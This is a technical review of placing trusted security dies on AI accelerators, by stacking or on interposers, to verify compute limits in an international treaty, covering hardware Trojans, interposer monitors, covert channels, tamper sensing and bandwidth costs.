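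| Co-processor on the board | 1–8 bytes | about 400 MHz | about 3 GB/s |
| Stacked die | up to 128 bytes | over 2 GHz | about 256 GB/s |

Each data rate is the width multiplied by the speed. On these figures, a stacked die could receive about 80 times as much data as a co-processor. A signal also takes more than 200 processor cycles to reach the co-processor.

The 2010 comparison was with a chip whose signals had to leave the package through a limited number of pins and cross the board on long wires, so it does not measure the advantage of stacking over an interposer. A die on an interposer has thousands of short wires inside the package. At the HBM4 standard's rate of 8 gigabits a second per wire, one memory stack sends about 2 terabytes a second across an interposer, 8 times the rate the 2010 paper gives for a stacked die. Stacking has also improved, but in the industry targets that Rea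 and Choudhary present, vertical links have roughly 2.4 times the data rate of side-by-side links for the same area, a much smaller advantage than 80 to 1.

The figure for the stacked design was also optimistic for its time. The 2013 article cites a stacked chip by Kim and colleagues with 64 processor cores on one die and memory on the other. That chip ran at 277 MHz and moved 63.8 gigabytes a second between the dies, a quarter of the rate in the comparison.

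The group's other argument is a stronger reason to prefer stacking over an interposer. A stacked die can connect to signals deep inside the processor, whereas a co-processor can monitor only those that reach the processor's pins. A die on an interposer is also limited to what the compute die sends out. The compute die's designer could route some internal signals to microbumps, but there would be room for far fewer than with stacking, and each would have to travel sideways to reach the security die. Stacking is therefore most useful for monitoring what never leaves the compute die, such as the contents of its internal memories, which Petrie's memory chiplet would miss.

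### False signals from the processor

All four circuits share a weakness that *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) points out. The taps and switches are part of the processor, so a malicious designer or manufacturer could make them fail or feed them false data.

A dishonest designer of an AI chip could defeat the security die in several ways. The designer could connect a tap to a small circuit that replays signals from a permitted workload while the real bus carries a forbidden one. A second wire could lead around a switch, so that data kept flowing after the security die had turned the switch off. A block with sleep transistors could have a hidden second connection to the power supply. The designer could also keep these features inactive until they received a secret trigger, so that the chip would pass every test before then. These features would need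 little silicon, and they could cause the security die to sign false reports even if the die itself had no flaws.

Huffmire and colleagues, who developed the control plane, conclude that a security die can be useful on an untrustworthy processor. They use "untrustworthy" to mean that the processor has accidental design flaws and may be running malicious software. They exclude hardware Trojans, which are circuits planted on purpose. They accept that on compromised hardware, nobody can be sure that a post carries the signal it is supposed to carry, and they add that finding any possible malicious change would in general require a brute-force search.

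Nabeel and colleagues' objection therefore does not invalidate the group's own results, but it is a serious obstacle to using the design in a treaty. A treaty has to account for the possibility that a compute die's maker has deliberately altered it, a case the group left out.

The objection matters most when the prover's own industry designs the compute die. If the prover imports its AI chips from the verifier's country, it had no part in building the taps, so the verifier has good reason to trust their signals. The prover instead has to worry about what the chip's maker has hidden. In a treaty between two states that both design AI chips, both sides would face the false-signal problem.

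### Which functions survive an untrustworthy processor

Huffmire and colleagues base their analysis on the rule from software security that a trusted component must not depend on a less trusted one. They go through the ways a security die might depend on the processor below it, three of which are particularly important for a treaty.

**Power.** If the security die gets its power through the processor, the processor can switch the die off. The paper suggests re-routing power from the processor to the security die, or sending it wirelessly.

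The processor can run hard enough to overheat the security die. A temperature sensor that shuts down the whole chip would prevent damage, but the processor could still disable the security die by triggering the shutdown.

**Communication.** The processor can read, alter or block any data that the security die sends out through it. Huffmire and colleagues consider separate connections for each die ideal, though possibly expensive. Other options are to reserve some of the package's pins for the security die, have the two dies use the same pins at different times, or use a short-range radio link to the circuit board.

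The parties could accept some of these dependencies for verification. Signatures and encryption would protect the security die's reports from being altered or read, even if the reports passed through the compute die. The compute die could still block them, but inspectors would notice the missing reports and could treat them as grounds for an inspection. The dependencies are a bigger problem for enforcement, because a security die without power cannot stop anything.

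The paper sorts the possible functions of a security die into three classes, which would differ greatly in how well they work if the compute die had been deliberately altered.

The safest services are those the security die performs by itself, such as storing keys, encrypting data and signing reports. They need only the data to work on from the processor, so even a malicious compute die could not extract a key through the posts if the designers built the interface properly.

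A security die can also control the processor's internal traffic. In Huffmire and colleagues' simplest example, two processor cores have no bus of their own and can communicate only through a bus in the security die. This is the stacked equivalent of the flexHEG interlock. The traffic itself passes through the security die, so the cores cannot send it a false copy. However, both cores are on the same piece of silicon, where a dishonest designer could hide a direct wire between them. Putting the cores on separate dies would remove that hiding place, which is one attraction of the interposer designs.

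Passive monitoring is the most vulnerable because it depends entirely on the taps. Huffmire and colleagues suggest two checks that would make deception harder. The security die could read the same value at several points in the processor and compare the readings. It could also redo some of the processor's work, as in DIVA, an earlier design in which a small, simple circuit checks the results of a much larger one.

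A compute die could defeat both checks by sending the security die a complete and consistent record of some other, harmless calculation. It would have to do this in real time at every tapped point, and the record would have to match whatever inspectors could observe from outside, such as network traffic. Having thousands of posts would make this harder by allowing taps at many points, but the designer of the compute die would know where all the taps were.

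### Splitting production between foundries

The group's later papers present stacking as a way to use a chip factory, or foundry, that the buyer does not trust. An ordinary commercial foundry makes the processor, a trusted foundry makes the security die, and a trusted facility joins them. Valamehr and colleagues compare this with three alternatives: running security software on an untrusted processor, having a trusted foundry make everything on one chip, and putting a security chip on the circuit board. In general, they expect stacking to use the least power and have the shortest delays, though they extrapolate this from other researchers' results.

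Producing the security die separately makes joint auditing easier. Huffmire and colleagues note that the die can use an older and much cheaper manufacturing process, such as 500 nm for a security die on a 90 nm processor. Its makers can follow stricter procedures, and evaluators can examine it without evaluating the processor. But putting all the security functions on one die makes them easier for an attacker to find. Huffmire and colleagues accept this because their design does not rely on secrecy. A treaty die with a published design would not rely on it either.

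Split production only partly answers the false-signal objection. It can ensure that the security die is genuine, but the taps are still in the processor, which comes from the untrusted foundry. Valamehr and colleagues acknowledge that splitting production would seem pointless if the processor had to be trustworthy anyway. They reply that the security die often does not have to depend on the processor. This holds for keys and encryption, but a die that reports on the processor's activity has to depend on the processor.

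They also compare their approach with a US intelligence research programme in which one foundry makes a die's transistors and a second, trusted foundry adds the wiring that connects them. They saw the handover of unfinished wafers between foundries as an unsolved problem, whereas companies had already joined separately finished dies. The programme's approach is also less suited to a treaty because it protects a design from the foundry that makes the transistors, while the treaty parties' main concern is the compute die's designer.

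None of this favours stacking over an interposer, because both placements use separately made dies. The comparison covers only security functions on the processor itself and on the circuit board. Stacking requires the two designs to fit together more closely. The compute die needs the group's special circuits and a post at each agreed position, so its designer has to cooperate with the verifier in far more detail than for a die that only handles signals already leaving the chip. A treaty would also need a bonding facility that both parties trusted, whereas national programmes of the kind the group had in mind need to satisfy only one government.

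The 2013 article argues that stacking at least makes the connections hard to reach from outside. An attacker would have to open the package and separate two tightly bonded dies, which is much harder than attaching probes to a circuit board. But the article assumes the stack has no special protection against tampering, and points out that professional attackers can grind a die away layer by layer.

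### Bilzor's execution monitor

Bilzor, a member of the group, worked directly on the problem that the other papers set aside. His *3D Execution Monitor (3D-EM)* (2011) proposed using a stacked circuit to detect malicious hardware in general-purpose processors. A UC Santa Barbara publication list shows that he and his colleagues followed this with a paper on detecting such hardware while the processor is running, a doctoral dissertation, and a 2012 paper on checking a processor against its security requirements.

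Most earlier methods looked for hidden circuits by comparing one processor or design with another, or by searching for rarely used parts of the design. Bilzor's approach starts from a security policy, which states what the processor may and may not do, and uses circuits to check for violations as it runs. This is attractive for a treaty because inspectors would not need a trusted copy of the compute die for comparison. But they would need a precise description of how the die should behave, which AI chip companies generally keep secret.

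The monitor would still depend on the processor for its information. It could catch a hidden circuit that made the processor break a rule at a point where the monitor had a genuine connection. A circuit that falsified the signals sent to the monitor would be harder to catch, unless the false signals also broke a rule. In 2013, after Bilzor's work, Valamehr and colleagues still described technology for detecting malicious circuits from a stacked die as "very immature". They did not believe that adding a security die to a processor full of such circuits could yet produce a highly trustworthy system.

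## Simulated designs that police traffic across an interposer

A stacked monitor depends on taps inside the processor, and a dishonest chip designer could feed those taps false signals. A research group centred on New York University avoids this by keeping every security circuit out of the processor. In its designs, untrusted dies can reach each other and the shared memory only through an interposer from a trusted factory. Circuits in the interposer check each message before letting it through, and because they check the message itself, an attacker can't evade them by supplying a false copy.

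The group had in mind a buyer, such as a government agency, who purchases dies on the open market and wants to use them safely. A treaty cannot count on the owner to be this cooperative. The evidence consists of simulations and detailed layouts from commercial design software. The papers report no manufactured chip.

### How the interposer checks a request

Nabeel and colleagues' 2019 example uses 64 ARM Cortex-M0 cores, which are small processors for simple devices. Four dies hold 16 cores each, and four more hold one megabyte of shared memory each. An active interposer carries the bus that links the dies.

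When a core writes to the shared memory, its request leaves the die through a microbump and enters a port in the interposer. The port adds the sender's identification number, which is fixed in the interposer's circuitry so that one core cannot impersonate another. The bus uses the memory address to route the request towards the right memory die. A circuit in front of that die, called a transaction monitor, compares the request with a list of stored policies.

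An address policy specifies a sender, a range of addresses and whether the sender may read, write or both. It defines the range with a 32-bit address and a mask, which marks the bits of the address that may vary. If the lowest 15 bits may vary, the policy covers 2¹⁵ = 32,768 consecutive addresses. The monitor can use a few simple bitwise operations to test for a match.

A data policy specifies a value that a particular sender may not write to a particular address range. The data reach the monitor one clock cycle after the address, so the monitor has to hold the request until it can check both.

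If the request passes, a filter forwards it to the memory. If it fails or matches no policy, the filter drops it and the sender receives an error message. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, adds that the check takes the same time whether or not the request passes. A hostile core therefore cannot use timing to find out which regions hold protected data. A small trusted core in the interposer writes the policies and receives an alert about each blocked request.

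The 2019 design blocked four violations in simulation. One core tried to reach memory outside its permitted region, and another tried to write a secret key into shared memory. In a third test, two cores ran the same calculation as a cross-check, and one tried to tamper with the other's stored result. In the fourth, a core tried to clear a flag that another core had set to reserve a shared resource.

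These tests are good evidence that the circuits follow their policies, but weaker evidence of security, because the researchers chose each violation and wrote a policy to match it. The data policies look especially easy to evade because they search for a fixed pattern of bits, and a malicious core could scramble the key before writing it out.

The forced route would probably be more useful to a treaty than these particular policies. Circuits in the same position could count the data passing between dies, record which dies communicate, or block a forbidden link.

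### The cost in speed and power

The two papers report the following results for the 64-core system. The longest signal delay limits how fast the clock can run.

| Design | Interposer process | Longest delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, without monitors | 65 nm | 10.5 ns | 347 mW |
| 2019, with monitors | 65 nm | 12.6 ns | 396 mW |
| 2019, with monitors | 90 nm | 17.2 ns | 450 mW |
| 2020, without monitors | 90 nm | 9.7 ns | 266 mW |
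| 2020, with monitors | 90 nm | 9.8 ns | 301 mW |

In the 2019 study, the monitors increased power by 14.1 per cent and delay by 20.2 per cent at 65 nm. Moving the interposer to an older 90 nm process increased power by a further 13.6 per cent and delay by a further 36 per cent, making the design about 64 per cent slower than the insecure one. This matters for a treaty because a factory that both sides trust may well use an older process.

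The 2020 study looks much better because it compares two 90 nm interposers. The monitors added 12.95 per cent to the power but only 1.13 per cent to the delay. Nabeel and colleagues explain that they kept a single-chip version fast by pipelining, which splits a long task into steps that run in successive clock cycles. Pipelining probably helped the interposer version too. It allows a faster clock, but each request may spend more cycles in the monitor, and the delay figure does not include those extra cycles.

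Each monitor in the 2020 baseline could hold 16 address policies and 16 data policies. Doubling the number of policies roughly doubled most of the overheads, though delay grew more slowly. Policing a treaty with a few simple rules would therefore add less overhead than policing one with many exceptions.

These percentages don't carry over to an AI chip. A monitor that checks one 32-bit word per cycle at about 100 MHz handles 0.4 gigabytes a second, and one HBM4 stack at the standard rate delivers about 5,000 times as much. Designers could run many monitors in parallel, but nobody appears to have published a layout for such an arrangement.

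A recent review by members of the group, also titled *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), reports a more favourable comparison, in which a secured system on an active interposer uses 3.2 per cent less power and 18.5 per cent less silicon than an unsecured system on a passive one. The active interposer achieves these savings by taking over other jobs, such as regulating voltage and strengthening signals on long wires. The security circuits still consume power, but these savings may more than offset it.

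Voltage regulators in the interposer could also help with enforcement. A security die stacked on a processor may depend on that processor for power. With a trusted active interposer, the processor would instead get its power through the interposer, so the treaty hardware could cut it off.

### Signals that break no memory rule

Two dies can communicate secretly through requests that are individually allowed. Chacon, Mandal and colleagues demonstrate this in *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) using cache coherence, which keeps different cores' copies of the same data consistent. Before a core writes to an address, the hardware may broadcast an instruction for all other cores to discard their copies. That instruction also goes to dies that have no right to use the data.

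In the attack, a spy program on one die writes to two groups of addresses, one representing 0 and the other 1. A hidden circuit in a second die reads the broadcasts and reconstructs the message. The 2019 monitors would not stop this, because the spy program accesses only memory it is allowed to use. In simulation, the channel carried 4.22 megabits a second and used 0.013 per cent of the network's capacity.

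At that speed, an attacker could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 60 microseconds, but leaking a terabyte of model weights would take 22 days. Such a channel is a serious danger to secrets but much less useful for evading a cap on training, because chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data.

Chacon and colleagues propose two sets of checkers inside the interposer. The first set sits where each die's traffic enters and checks the sender, message type and memory region. The second set sits beside the memory controllers and keeps broadcasts from reaching dies without access to the region. In a simulated system of 64 cores on eight dies, the checkers hid the spy's messages from the second die and caught the forged messages the researchers injected.

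The checkers slowed programs by about 4 per cent on average, but they slowed one by about 27 per cent. That program's data was often missing from the caches, so more of its requests had to cross the interposer. When programs ran in pairs, the results ranged from 5 per cent slower to 6 per cent faster. The speedups came from filtering out unnecessary broadcasts, which left more room for other traffic.

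AI chips also fetch large amounts of data from outside the compute die, which suggests their losses could be closer to the worst case. But the data they will need is generally known in advance, so they can request it early and hide some of the delay. The simulations used general-purpose processors, so they don't show which effect would be larger for AI chips.

If a checker at a die's entrance detects a violation, it stops the whole system. Chacon and colleagues chose this because shutting out a single die without causing a deadlock would require major changes to the coherence mechanism. The prover in a treaty might object because a false alarm could interrupt a long training run, and anyone who found a way to trigger alarms could use them for sabotage.

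### Three places for the security logic

All of these results are for logic inside an active interposer. Whether they also apply to a separate security die mounted on an interposer depends largely on how the wires run.

| Arrangement | Traffic it can observe | Traffic it can block | What auditors have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic inside an active interposer | Everything between dies | Everything between dies | The interposer's circuits and wiring |
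| Security die as a hub on a passive interposer | Everything routed through the hub | Everything routed through the hub | The security die and the interposer's wiring |
| Security die beside the compute die | Only what other dies send it | None, unless it has a shutdown line | The security die, plus some way to test what it receives |

An active interposer can put a monitor on each link, so traffic needs no detour. But the parties to a treaty would have to audit a very large piece of silicon beneath all the other dies. Its logic may be sparse, though. Williams and colleagues give a utilisation of only 2.68 per cent. Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining the logic to a small area, so that the manufacturer could make a small chip like Intel's embedded bridges instead of a complete active interposer. An audited bridge on the compute die's network connections would come close to the security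 die that treaty proposals call for.

The interposer could also help verify its own wiring. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, propose sending signals along two routes of nominally equal length and recording which arrives first. Tiny manufacturing differences make the pattern of results unique to each interposer, and an added circuit or detour would change that pattern. Their simulated design takes up at most 0.23 per cent of the interposer's area. It requires an interposer whose routes can change after manufacture, which is still a research technology. It also does not address dies that are malicious by design. But a similar check might show inspectors that nobody has swapped or rewired an interposer since they last tested it.

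If the interposer is passive, the designer can route all the compute die's outside connections through a security die. Nabeel and colleagues mentioned this option in 2019 and warned that it might limit bandwidth. In 2020 they called such a die a "bottleneck" and argued that having to manufacture both it and the interposer in trusted factories could make the approach uneconomical.

The economic objection is weaker for a treaty, because the parties need an audited die anyway. The interposer would also be simpler to inspect, since it holds only wires. Whether the bottleneck is a problem depends on which traffic the treaty requires the die to handle.

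The third arrangement, a security die beside the compute die, loses most of the protection. Williams and colleagues point out that such a die receives only what the network sends it, so a malicious die can act unobserved. The malicious die could also send it false signals, as it could to a stacked monitor. This arrangement is the easiest to add to an existing package and may be enough for storing keys or signing reports, but it cannot provide the forced route that the interposer designs rely on.

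Aghanoury and colleagues, from UCLA and Intel Labs, distinguish security functions that mainly need space for logic, such as encryption, from those that mainly need connections, such as monitoring. Encryption is therefore better suited to a small die. A monitor may need little logic but so many contacts that they determine the size of the die.

They also simulated the effect of waiting for a distant security circuit by making a processor pause for two or eight clock cycles at certain instructions, some frequent and others rare. They concluded that checks on frequent events should stay on the processor, while checks on rare events are good candidates for a security chiplet. By this reasoning, a security die acting as a gate could approve a new workload or renew a licence, but it should not have to approve every instruction. The delays hardly matter for a die that only taps the traffic.

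In the cost model, separate chiplets are cheaper once a company makes more than six variants of a product, because it can reuse the same security chiplet in all of them. The model starts with a system of only 20 square millimetres, so the threshold may be quite different for AI chips. Such reuse suits a treaty that would put one audited die into many makers' products.

### The cost of carrying memory traffic

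How bad is the bottleneck? Memory traffic is the hardest case. The power needed to move it from one die to another is

power = bytes per second × 8 × energy per bit.

An AI accelerator from the generation before HBM4 typically carries 8 terabytes a second of HBM traffic on 8,192 data wires. A 2026 design with eight HBM4 stacks, running at the standard's rate of 8 gigabits a second per wire, would have 16,384 data wires and carry 16.4 terabytes a second.

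Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* lists the UCIe standard's energy targets as 0.25 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for side-by-side links on advanced packaging, and less than 0.05 for vertical links at a 9 µm pitch. Slides from the UCIe Consortium (2025) give a target of 0.5 to 0.75 picojoules per bit for the faster side-by-side links in version 3.0.

| One crossing between dies | 8 TB/s, 8,192 wires | 16.4 TB/s, 16,384 wires |
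|---|---|---|
| Side by side, 0.5 pJ per bit | 32 W | 66 W |
| Side by side, 0.25 pJ per bit | 16 W | 33 W |
| Face to face, 0.05 pJ per bit | 3.2 W | 6.6 W |
| Contact area at 40 µm pitch | 13 mm² | 26 mm² |
| Contact area at 9 µm pitch | 0.7 mm² | 1.3 mm² |

Face-to-face bonding therefore uses a tenth to a fifth as much energy to carry the same data. These figures are design targets, not measurements, and they cover only the links. The circuits that inspect the data would need additional power.

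Comparing contact areas exaggerates the advantage of bonding because it treats every contact as carrying data at the same speed. UCIe's vertical links run at no more than 4 gigabits a second per contact, while its side-by-side links can run many times faster. Intel's table lists up to 1,350 gigabytes a second per square millimetre for side-by-side links and 4,000 for vertical ones. At those densities, the HBM4 design's traffic would need about 12 square millimetres of side-by-side links or 4 of vertical links, a ratio of three to one rather than twenty to one.

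Side-by-side links also need room along the edges of the dies. According to *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of chiplets for self-driving cars, UCIe links on advanced packaging carry at most 1,317 gigabytes a second per millimetre of edge. The security die would need at least 12 mm of edge to receive the HBM4 traffic, and another 12 mm to send it on if the die were a gate. UCIe 3.0 roughly doubles the capacity per millimetre but uses more energy. *Updates on UCIe Technology* (Das Sharma, 2024) gives a maximum reach of less than 2 mm for these links, so the security die would have to sit almost against the compute die, where the HBM stacks also need to be.

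A tap on an interposer adds one crossing, because it sends a second copy of the data to the security die. A gate between the compute die and its memory also adds one, because the data make two short trips instead of one. At 0.25 picojoules per bit, either extra crossing would consume 33 W in the HBM4 example. A face-to-face gate might add two vertical crossings, one into the security die and one back, which would consume about 13 W.

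Petrie's chiplet under the memory could avoid the extra crossing. SemiAnalysis reports that Marvell showed at ECTC 2026 how custom HBM can take over interface logic from the accelerator and shorten the wiring in the package.

The figures are much smaller for network traffic. An H100's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second. Moving that data would take 1.8 W across an interposer and 0.4 W across a face-to-face bond, and the links would need about 0.7 mm of edge in each direction. Even at four times that data rate, moving the data across an interposer would take only about 7 W. A security die acting as a hub for network traffic is therefore unlikely to be much of a bottleneck, and hybrid bonding's energy savings would hardly matter.

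Sampling would also narrow the gap for memory traffic. Copying 1 per cent of the HBM4 traffic across an interposer would take about a third of a watt. But if the compute die sends the samples, it can identify the data that the security die will examine and could falsify only that data. An active interposer could choose the samples itself without revealing them to the compute die.

Hybrid bonding's energy advantage is decisive only if the security die must receive most of the memory traffic. If the die polices network links or checks random samples, an interposer has ample capacity.

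### What traffic between dies can reveal

An interposer cannot observe a calculation that stays inside the compute die, however well it monitors traffic. Nabeel et al. and Chacon et al. both exclude attacks between cores on the same die. Their example systems spread 64 small cores over several dies, so much of their activity must cross the interposer. An AI accelerator packs thousands of arithmetic units into each compute die, and most data passing between them never leaves the die.

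This is awkward for a treaty that limits the number of arithmetic operations, because the amount of traffic does not reveal that number. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the usual method takes about 2*n*³ operations. The compute die has to read both matrices and write the result, so it moves at least 3*n*² numbers. At two bytes per number,

operations per byte ≤ 2*n*³ / (6*n*²) = *n* / 3.

For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this is about 340 operations per byte, and for matrices with 8,192 it is about 2,700. The same number of bytes could therefore accompany eight times as much arithmetic. A monitor that also sees the addresses may be able to work out the matrix sizes and make a better estimate, but it would still miss any extra work on data already inside the die. The die's maximum speed sets an upper bound on that work, but a bound that assumes constant full use would be far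 too high for many honest operators.

The pattern of traffic contains more information than its total volume. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) describe the movement of weights and intermediate results between chiplets during language-model inference as highly predictable. They warn that a malicious chiplet might use this traffic to reconstruct a model's architecture or steal its weights. A treaty monitor could learn the same information. However, they say researchers have yet to study this danger on systems with chiplets from several vendors, and they report no experiment that measures how much the traffic reveals.

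Training should be recognisable because the chip keeps updating the model's weights, whereas a chip that is only running a model rereads the same ones. A monitor could look for large regions of memory that the chip reads in full, rewrites and then reads again. Counting writes would not be enough, because running a language model also makes the chip store and later retrieve a lot of temporary data.

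Chips that train a model together usually exchange large batches of data over the network at regular intervals. This pattern could help show how many chips are involved, even if the monitor cannot read the data. But operators also spread large models over many chips just to run them, so heavy traffic between chips does not prove training is under way.

These signs come from honest workloads, and a prover could try to disguise them. Adding dummy traffic would be easy, but it would usually make a chip look busier, which would do little to hide a large training run. It would be better to encrypt the data in memory and make the updates look like the temporary data of an ordinary chatbot. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a monitor in the package could detect this.

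The monitor's task would be easier if the prover had to declare each workload in advance. It could then check whether the sizes, order and timing of the transfers fit the declaration. Recomputing random samples, as Petrie proposes, would be a stronger test, but it would require access to the unencrypted traffic, which may include the model's weights. Giving a security die this access would let it verify more, but would also increase the harm to the prover if the die leaked.

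## Security analyses of how each placement could be bypassed

A security die can report only on a compute die connected to it. The prover could interrupt that connection, perhaps replacing the die at one end with an imitation, or set compute dies aside before anyone attaches security dies to them.

Most of the evidence comes from threat analyses, in which researchers work out who handles each part of a package and what those people could do to it. These studies can identify ways to bypass a placement and suggest which look harder, but they rarely measure how much effort each would take. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier research on attacks between dies in one package. The studies also tend to cover one placement at a time. Williams and colleagues, for instance, leave face-to-face bonding out of their review.

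### Interposer wiring and buried bonds

On an interposer, the link between the security die and the compute dies runs through a separate layer of silicon. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues note in *ToSHI* (2022) that connections in a separate layer are easier to trace than those inside a single chip. They expect counterfeiters to copy the layer and assemble cloned packages. A prover with its own packaging plant could use the same skills to mount genuine compute dies beside a fake security die.

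In a face-to-face stack, the link is an array of copper bonds between two pieces of silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Approaches To Limit Cyberattacks On Hardware* quotes a security specialist at the chip company Rambus who considers stacked connections significantly harder to reach without detection. *3D ICs and Integrated Circuit Security*, a 2008 paper from the stacked-chip maker Tezzaron, claims that prying the layers apart would destroy the circuitry. Both companies had products to sell. Tezzaron was also writing about reverse engineering, where the attacker wants to study the whole stack, whereas someone violating a treaty needs only the compute die to survive.

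An attacker gains nothing by breaking the bonds between the security die and the compute die if the compute die needs them to work. If the bonds are only taps, breaking them lets the chip run without the security die, even if there are thousands of them. In the stacked designs by Valamehr and colleagues, the processor could work without any of the bonds.

The outer surfaces of a stack are another weakness, because instruments can read some circuits through the back of a die. Knechtel and colleagues propose wrapping the stack in a shield of fine wires, which they believe only vertical stacking makes possible. However, they consider back-to-back stacking the most suitable arrangement because it puts the vulnerable backs on the inside, whereas face-to-face bonding leaves them on the outside. This reduces the stack's advantage over an interposer but doesn't reverse it, since dies on an interposer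 also have exposed backs.

The patent application *Tamper Sensor for 3-Dimensional Die Stack* (2025) describes a network of sensors across the top of a stack, and the die below reads these sensors through TSVs. A similar network might protect the exposed back of a face-to-face pair, but the upper die would need TSVs to connect it.

### Authenticated links

Authentication lets each die check that it is connected to the right partner. One die sends a random number, and the other returns a code that it can compute only with its secret key. The two then agree on a temporary key to protect later messages, which they number so that nobody can replay old ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, an article built around Rambus products, recommends that dies authenticate again after every reset or loss of power.

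This defence probably suits an interposer better, because side-by-side links already have interface circuits at both ends, where designers could add the checks. A face-to-face tap may be just a wire carrying an internal signal, and adding cryptography to thousands of such wires would make the bond much less simple.

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for encryption allows 75 operations per byte, about 25 of them for authentication. By this rough measure, authenticating all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 3.8 per cent of its computing power, and authenticating its NVLink traffic about 1.1 per cent. Authenticating only commands and reports would take far less. But authentication would not stop a genuine compute die from sending false signals.

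The parties also have to secure the step in which a die receives its identity. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers an attack in which a testing facility copies a chip's identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. A treaty die could generate its secret key internally so the facility never handles the key, and both parties could witness the registration.

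### Sensing a broken connection

The simplest continuity sensor sends a signal along a chain of joints that crosses back and forth between the dies. If one joint breaks, the signal stops. An attacker might bridge the gap with another wire, so *3D Hardware Canaries* proposes a chain of small circuits at the corners of a three-dimensional wire cage. Each circuit applies its own function to the previous result, so a challenge *m* should produce the answer

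F*ₙ*(… F₂(F₁(*m*)) …).

A wrong answer shows that some part of the chain is damaged. The paper reports preliminary results on silicon, but none for a security die that monitors a separate compute die.

Continuity sensing works better with face-to-face bonding because the sensing chain can cross the bond at many points under the security die. On an interposer, the chain can check only the joints and wires that connect the two dies. In either placement, part of the chain lies in the compute die, whose designer could build in a shortcut. Continuity sensing is therefore better at catching an owner who tampers with a finished chip than a designer who planned the deception.

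The most relevant experiment, *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025), used a commercial FPGA made of several dies on a passive silicon interposer. Circuits on one die draw power at chosen frequencies, and sensors on the same die measure the tiny changes in signal delay caused by the varying voltage. Altering a neighbouring die or the interposer changes the electrical behaviour of the shared power wiring, so the readings no longer match a trusted reference. The verifier chooses the circuits, sensors and frequencies at random each time, so an attacker cannot pass by replaying recorded readings.

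Monfared and colleagues report detecting hidden circuits in neighbouring dies and tampering with the interposer. The method needs no signal connection to the neighbour, so a malicious compute die would have no taps to falsify. But the reference readings must come from an untampered package, because they would include the effects of any malicious circuit present from the start. The readings also change when a neighbouring FPGA die is reconfigured, so checks on an AI chip might have to wait until the chip is in a known, idle state. Two dies bonded face to face could also share power wiring, but the experiment did not include such a pair.

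### Diverting compute dies before assembly

None of these checks helps if a compute die never receives a security die. Researchers have designed ways to authenticate dies without a trusted assembler, which would suit a treaty between rivals. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the check over several dies so that none is a single point of failure. These schemes can detect a fake die in a package that someone checks, but a diverted compute die is genuine, and the prover would never submit its package for checking.

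Placement affects when someone could divert compute dies that don't yet have a security die. With an interposer, the security die joins the compute die during packaging, after the factory has cut the wafer and tested the dies. Loose compute dies may pass through several sites before packaging. With face-to-face bonding, the assembler can attach security dies while the compute dies are still part of a wafer. Inspectors could then count wafers instead of loose dies, but they would still have to follow every wafer from the foundry to the bonding machine.

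A standard 300 mm wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest compute dies, so 10,000 of them would fill about 170 wafers. The prover might find it easier to report good dies as defective. If a foundry made a million dies, overstating the failure rate by one percentage point would hide 10,000 of them. Inspectors would have to account for rejected dies under both placements.

Compute dies that can work without a security die, as Valamehr and colleagues' optional add-on requires, are easier to divert, whether the security die is meant to go beside them or on top. The prover has to package and hide the diverted dies but does not have to defeat any security hardware.

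### Making the compute die depend on the security die

The remedy is a compute die that cannot do useful work without the security die. A simple version holds the compute die in reset, where its circuits do not run, until the security die sends a fresh authenticated message. The enclave in *Security Enclave Architecture* also holds other parts of a chip in reset while it transfers their identities.

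Making the compute die depend on the security die for memory is stronger, because the compute die needs memory throughout its work. The security die could hold the keys that decrypt the contents of the HBM, or contain circuits that the compute die needs to reach the HBM. If all memory traffic has to pass through the security die, face-to-face bonding has the advantage in energy and contact area. If the security die only supplies keys, an interposer link is enough, but the compute die must then decrypt the data itself and keep the keys from leaking.

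A face-to-face stack can also route the compute die's power and outside signals through the security die's TSVs, so that the compute die cannot run without something in that position. A dummy die with the right conductors could replace the genuine one, but attaching it would require hybrid bonding, and probably fewer factories can do that than microbump assembly. This would hinder a state without such a factory, but not one that already makes stacked chips.

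Whichever connection the parties choose, a single switch inside the compute die would be an obvious target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks through an AI chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.4 per cent of a chip with 100 billion. The paper addresses stolen and diverted chips, but each block in a treaty chip could require approval from the security die. An owner would then have to defeat many blocks instead of one. But if the prover designed the compute die, inspectors would still have to confirm that the blocks were genuine and that no version of the die lacked them.

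AI chips would be easier to count if every compute die needed its own security die to work. The number of working chips could not then exceed the number of security dies, which the parties could make and register under joint supervision. In work on counterfeiting, Vashistha and colleagues similarly point out that an assembler cannot overproduce complete packages without obtaining extra dies. This limit on working chips holds only if each pair of dies has its own secret. Petrie and Aarne warn that if every chip depends on the same protected firmware, a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it and unlock every chip.

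### What a strong enclosure changes

A protective enclosure around the package would guard the link under either placement. The enclosure can show that someone has opened it, or react by erasing keys and disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a design in which the enclosure wall contains a conductive mesh whose exact electrical properties determine a secret key. Damaging the mesh changes the key, so the security die can no longer sign valid reports.

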